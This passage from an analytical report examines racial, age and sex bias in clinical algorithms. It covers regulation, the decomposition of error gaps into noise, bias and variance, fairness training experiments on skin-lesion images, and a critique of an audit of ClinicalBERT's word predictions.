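The search therefore starts from a tool's inputs, which are a poor guide to the problems described so far. A hospital would easily find a kidney equation with a multiplier for race. It would also have to examine the care management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, because that algorithm used age and sex, but none of the inputs would point to race. The search might miss a model that used only past spending and postcode. The ban on discrimination would still apply to that model, but someone would first have to suspect a problem. The rule probably covers nH Predict, which uses age, according to the plaintiffs,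 and which UnitedHealth describes as a tool for planning care.

Organisations also have no agreed test to run. *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023) noted that the 2022 draft of the rule didn't say how to prevent discrimination. The paper reviewed 109 articles on reducing racial bias in algorithms and found no consensus on a best method. Only seven articles compared different methods, and only one described a method applied in clinical practice. The final rule requires "reasonable efforts", which leaves much of the choice to each organisation. Hospitals also don't have to publish what they find, so even a thorough check may add nothing to the public evidence.

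Most of the rule was still in force in 2026, after a federal court struck down some of its provisions in Tennessee v. Kennedy in October 2025. HHS (2026) says that those provisions concerned gender identity and that the core protections remain. The duty to check decision tools for discrimination by race, age and disability therefore still applies.

Federal requirements are becoming narrower, according to Runquist (2026) in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*. Runquist urges hospital leaders to demand information from the companies that sell them AI, and offers model contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it. A large hospital system might secure these terms, but a small one has less bargaining power. Checks also depend on patient data, so the Medicare agency's 2025 decision to stop collecting some race and ethnicity data on dialysis patients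 makes them harder.

WISeR could still produce unusually good evidence. Medicare's records include patients' age, whether they qualified through disability and whether they also have Medicaid, which is a rough sign of low income. The agency could use these records to compare approvals, waits and appeals between groups. It would also have to compare how many equally ill people in each group received the services before and after the pilot began, because denial counts miss patients whose doctors stopped requesting approval.

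## Experiments that separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model

A hospital whose model misses more sick people in one group than in others can collect better records, train the model differently or choose another label to predict. These remedies cost different amounts and address different causes, so the right choice depends on what is causing the misses. Researchers disagree about which cause usually matters most.

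Many researchers blame bias in clinical AI mainly on the data, citing unequal care, wrong labels and groups that make up a small share of the training data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2025), a set of international recommendations, calls data "one major source of bias". Joseph Alderman, a researcher quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society*, traces the problem further back, to the inequality that keeps some people from getting care at all.

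The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker put more of the blame on the model, arguing in 2021 that fixing the data is not enough. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, developers can fix data only if they know in advance which patient characteristics matter and have recorded them completely, which is rare. Even then, a model may infer those characteristics from other details, so developers also have to examine how they built it. For example, if the training objective is to minimise average error, a small improvement for 95% of patients counts 19 times as much as the same improvement for the other 5%.

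A third explanation is the choice of what to predict. *The doctor's blind spot*, a blog post, attributes the bias in the care management algorithm to a "single design choice", the use of spending as a proxy for need. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, attributes the same bias to the training data.

### What counts as data

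The two accounts of the care management algorithm agree on the facts and differ only on whether a label is part of the data. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* treats labelling and the choice of variables as human bias, separate from bias in the data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) counts the choice of variables as part of data collection. Leaving out a useful blood test is therefore a design mistake under the first definition and a data problem under the second.

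It seems more useful to describe the care management algorithm's bias as the result of a design choice. The hospital's records contained both costs and illnesses, and training the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost changed which patients were selected, without any new data.

A gap may also be impossible to split into a share from the data and a share from the model. In the earlier postcode example, either correcting the label or removing every clue to the patient's group from the model's inputs would have removed the whole gap, because the gap needed both causes.

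Hospitals can act before the dispute is settled. According to GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026), a *Lancet Digital Health* editorial argues that hospitals must address both biased training data and the setting in which they use a model.

### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag proved that a model's average error in any group is the sum of three parts:

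error = noise + bias + variance

The gap in error between two groups is therefore the difference in noise, plus the difference in bias, plus the difference in variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction would make, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias, in the narrow technical sense used here, is how far the model's average prediction over many possible training sets is from the best possible prediction. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another.

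Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will spend in hospital next year. Among group A patients with a certain record, half will spend three days and half will spend five. Group B's records contain less information, so the same record covers a wider range of patients, of whom half will spend two days and half will spend six. The best prediction is four days in both groups.

The developers train the model many times, each time on a different sample of past patients. Every trained version predicts four days for group A. For group B, which has few patients in each sample, half the versions predict two days and half predict four, for an average of three. The table gives the squared errors.

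| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 4 | 3 | Record more about each patient |
| Bias | 0 | 1 | 1 | Use a model that can fit both groups |
| Variance | 0 | 1 | 1 | Train on more patients from group B |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 5 | |

Adding patients from group B, as is usually recommended, would remove at most one point of the five-point gap. The largest part of the gap comes from information missing from the records, and adding more records that lack the same information wouldn't reduce that part.

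The same split works for false negative rates. When a model's usual yes-or-no answer is wrong, though, variance reduces the error, because an unstable model will sometimes give the right answer by chance.

The theorem also explains why forcing a model to be equally accurate for everyone can backfire. If noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their errors unless it gets more information or makes worse predictions than it could. In the example, perfect training would still leave errors of 1 and 4. A developer could equalise them by predicting about 5.7 days for group A instead of 4, but this would raise group A's error to 4 without helping group B. Researchers call this levelling down. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) uses the same three terms to analyse image models.

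The theorem treats the recorded outcome as the truth, which seriously limits its use for questions about access. Chen and colleagues say that historical bias in labels is outside the scope of their work. In the earlier spending example, the model predicted everyone's costs exactly, so noise, bias and variance were all zero in both groups, but the programme still missed half of the sick people in group B. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers often call noise "label bias", which makes this limitation easy to overlook.

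### Testing the split on hospital notes

Chen and colleagues applied their method to 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. A simple model used the notes from each patient's first 48 hours to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Death is a good label here because hospitals rarely record it wrongly.

The model made the fewest errors for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though White patients made up 71%. Its error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were very different, although the two groups died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%). Small groups are more likely to have extreme results by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the large differences across all five ethnic groups. A group's share of the training data and its death rate therefore don't fully explain how well a model works for it.

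Training the model on more patients reduced errors in every group and narrowed some of the gaps between groups. The researchers then looked for types of patient with especially large gaps. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and among heart patients from 5% to 20%. A developer could use a result like this to decide what else to record, such as how far a cancer has spread.

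The clearest effect of sample size came from a different task, predicting from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates between women and men by 40%. The researchers estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

They also found that training a separate model for each group, which might seem fairer, increased errors in both groups because each model had data from fewer people.

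Noise, bias and variance are much harder to measure than to define. A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples, but separating noise from bias requires knowing the best possible prediction, which nobody does. In the income data, estimates of the noise for men were between 0.1% and 4% with one method and between 10% and 19% with another, so at least one of those ranges must be wrong. Comparing two models that use the same features is more reliable, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

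### When the same records have different causes

The decomposition treats a gap as a statistical quantity and doesn't ask how the data came to differ between groups. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, start from that question. They define dataset bias as whatever even a perfect model would learn from a biased dataset, and they describe three types:

- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group's data. If some racial groups have trouble getting to a skin clinic, the clinic's records will give a misleading picture of how common skin cancer is among them.
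- **Presentation:** the same disease looks different in different groups. If doctors in one area refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere, the scans from that area will show more advanced disease.
- **Annotation:** similar patients get different labels. Software that extracts diagnoses from X-ray reports may work better in English than in Spanish.

Each type can also reflect a real difference that a model should use. For example, Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a model that ignored signs of age in a brain scan would make worse predictions.

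Different causes can produce the same data. Suppose a hospital's records list a disease in 200 of 1,000 patients in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. Group B may have half the risk, or both groups may be equally ill and doctors may have missed half of the cases in group B. The correct average risk for group B is 10% in the first case and 20% in the second. It is impossible to determine which is correct from these records alone.

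The remedies differ too. If the sick people in group B never reached the hospital, developers could correct the rate by giving the 100 recorded cases more weight. If doctors saw those people but missed the disease, extra weight on the recorded cases would not be enough, because another 100 sick patients would still be labeled healthy. Someone would have to examine the patients or their scans again. And if group B really has a lower risk, either correction would make the model worse.

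Jones and colleagues conclude that every method of measuring or reducing bias depends on assumptions about what caused it, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) repeats the point. This explains why the X-ray datasets alone could not settle the argument over missed disease on chest X-rays. Outside evidence can settle such questions, as the blood tests in UK Biobank did for undiagnosed diabetes.

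Distinguishing the three types is less helpful when several occur together, which is probably common. Jones and colleagues knew of no method for medical images that could correct an unfair difference while keeping a fair one. Their examples illustrate what could happen but don't show how often each type occurs.

### Changing the patients or the training method

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing only one thing. Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) varied the ratio of men to women in the medical images used for training. They found, as their title states, that gender imbalance "produces biased classifiers".

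This is good evidence that the mix of patients can cause a gap, but it doesn't show that an uneven mix explains the gap in any particular hospital. In Chen's data, one of the smallest groups had the fewest errors, and the cancer-slide models sometimes performed unequally even when the groups were about the same size.

Other experiments keep the patients the same and change the training. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (August 2026) reported that a new method nearly halved the gap in missed skin cancers while making the model more accurate. According to the article, this refutes the excuse that high performance inevitably brings bias. The article links to a paper in npj Digital Medicine, which first appeared as the preprint *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025).

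One experiment used 10,015 images of skin lesions and divided the patients into six groups by age and sex. The model compares each image with written diagnoses and picks the closest match. The new training method measures how much better the correct diagnosis matches than the closest wrong one, and penalises the model if the distribution of this margin differs between groups. The method requires patients' age and sex only during training, not when a clinic uses the model.

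The table compares this method with some of the others that Zhang and colleagues tried. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of cancers detected, in percentage points.

| Training method | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 50 |
| Repeat images from smaller groups | 0.96 | 31 |
| Give images different weights by group | 0.97 | 28 |
| Concentrate on the worst-performing group | 0.92 | 46 |
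| Hide the patient's group from the learned representation | 0.96 | 42 |
| New method | 0.97 | 26 |

The experiment shows that the same images can lead to very different gaps. But simple reweighting achieved an improvement of 22 points, compared with 24 for the new method, with the same AUC. Concentrating on the worst-performing group hardly helped, although a similar method had closed an age gap in detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. That fits the argument that no single method works on every dataset.

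Reweighting also shows that a change to the data can be hard to distinguish from a change to the model. Counting a patient's error twice has much the same effect on training as including the patient twice. Zhang and colleagues class reweighting as a change to the data, but others could fairly call it a change to the training objective.

The size of the improvement is much less certain than the headline figures suggest. The test images included only 13 cancers in women aged 40 or under and eight in men of that age. Standard training missed five of the 13 and three of the eight, and the new method missed two in each group. In the headline figures, the largest gap fell from 50 points to 26, but in the paper's counts for all six groups, it fell from about 28 to 20. The headline figures average three training runs, which may explain part of the discrepancy. If the new method had caught one more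 cancer among the younger men, the remaining gap would have been about 10 points instead of 20.

The paper nevertheless reports a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the improvement was due to chance. Treating 50% and 26% as shares of all 1,990 test images gives exactly the paper's test statistic, but the gap depends mostly on 21 cancers.

Overall, the new method missed 46 of 379 cancers, compared with 64 under standard training, and it missed fewer in every group.

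Zhang and colleagues also found that standard training on the skin images widened the gap in seven of eight models, and they conclude that the method itself makes models less fair. But part of the gap widened simply because some of the models hardly worked before this training. One model's AUC rose by 0.43. Since AUC can't exceed 1, it started at 0.57 or lower, and guessing gives 0.50. Random guessing misses cancers about equally often in every group, so almost any useful model will have a larger gap.

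Part of the gap may also come from using one threshold for groups with very different risks, as in the earlier X-ray example. Cancer appeared in 6% of images of women aged 40 or under and 38% of images of men over 60.

In a second test, on eye photographs, the new method narrowed the gap in detecting glaucoma from 41 points to 31, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.72. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) also found that a form of reweighting worked better than an explicit fairness penalty when some groups were very small. Whether an improvement for one characteristic, such as race, carried over to another depended on how balanced the groups were in the data.

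### Does ClinicalBERT contradict its training text?

If a model is more biased than its training data, the model must have added some of the bias. This is hard to establish because it requires measuring the bias in the training data. Yang and colleagues found that the rate of missed disease differed more between patient groups for a chest X-ray model than for three radiologists. This doesn't establish that the model amplified the bias in its training data, because it had learned from reports by other doctors at a different hospital.

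Soetan attempted the comparison directly by auditing ClinicalBERT, a language model that was trained on notes from a Boston hospital and predicts a missing word from the words around it. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, described the patient in each as, for example, a Black woman or a White man, and hid one word. Soetan then compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "requested".

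Soetan also counted how often these words appeared in the notes of each racial group. "Requested" appeared 8.5 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 4.5 times in White patients' notes, yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black patients than for White men. Of the 32 significant differences the paper reports, 21 went in the opposite direction from the notes. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mostly from the model, and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

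The number 32 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which mentions and lists only 17 significant findings. Based on the paper's word counts, 13 of those contradict the notes and three agree with them. The remaining finding concerns White women and can't be checked, because the word counts don't separate women from men. The share of contradictions, 13 of 16, is therefore higher than Soetan reports, but it comes from half as many findings.

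Many of these findings are weak. The statistics imply that the result for "confused" comes from five sentences and the result for "agitated" from nine. Soetan reports that all 17 findings survived a correction for multiple comparisons, but that is possible only if the correction left out every comparison that wasn't significant. The findings involve seven words, each tested for seven groups. Correcting for all 49 comparisons would leave five findings, all about Black patients.

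The word counts are small too. The published rates are consistent with a sample of about 13,000 words from Black patients' notes and 2,100 from Asian patients' notes, although the full collection covers more than 40,000 patients. In a sample of that size, "agitated" would appear six times in Black patients' notes, compared with 5.7 times at the rate in White patients' notes. The model's lower probability for Black patients therefore contradicts a difference of only about a third of one occurrence. "Agreed" has the same problem. Of the five findings that would survive the correction, only the two about "requested" contradict a sizeable difference in the notes.

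Even a solid contradiction wouldn't show that the model had created the bias. ClinicalBERT was built from BERT, which had already been trained on a large amount of general text, and it could have inherited the associations from that text. Soetan also grouped the notes by the race in the hospital's records, but the model can learn what usually accompanies the word "Black" only from text that contains the word. In Ahsan and Wallace's study, only 4.3% of discharge summaries from the same hospital mentioned race.

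"Amplification" is a misleading name for the result because it normally means making an existing difference larger, whereas Soetan uses it for differences that go in the opposite direction from the notes. "Refused" appeared twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, but the model made it less likely for Black women. If ClinicalBERT helped to write notes, this reversal might even spare some patients a label that makes doctors less willing to help them.

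A better test would first run the 98 sentences through the original BERT to see which differences existed before it was trained on clinical notes. Researchers could then train one copy of BERT on the notes and another on the same notes with the words "Black" and "White" swapped. Differences that reversed in the second copy would come from the notes, while those that stayed the same would come from the text BERT was first trained on or from the model itself.
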